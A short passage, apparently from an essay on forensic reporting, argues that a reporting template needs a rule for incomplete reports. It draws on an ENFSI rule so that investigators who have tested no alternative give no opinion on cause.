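The format also needs a rule for reports that can't fill every layer. *Transparent reporting in forensic Science* warns that templates solve only some of the problems of open reporting. An investigator can still write "not available" in every important box. ENFSI's rule about missing alternatives could apply here. An investigator who has tested no alternative, or who can't give the other side the records, would describe the log's contents and offer no opinion on the cause.
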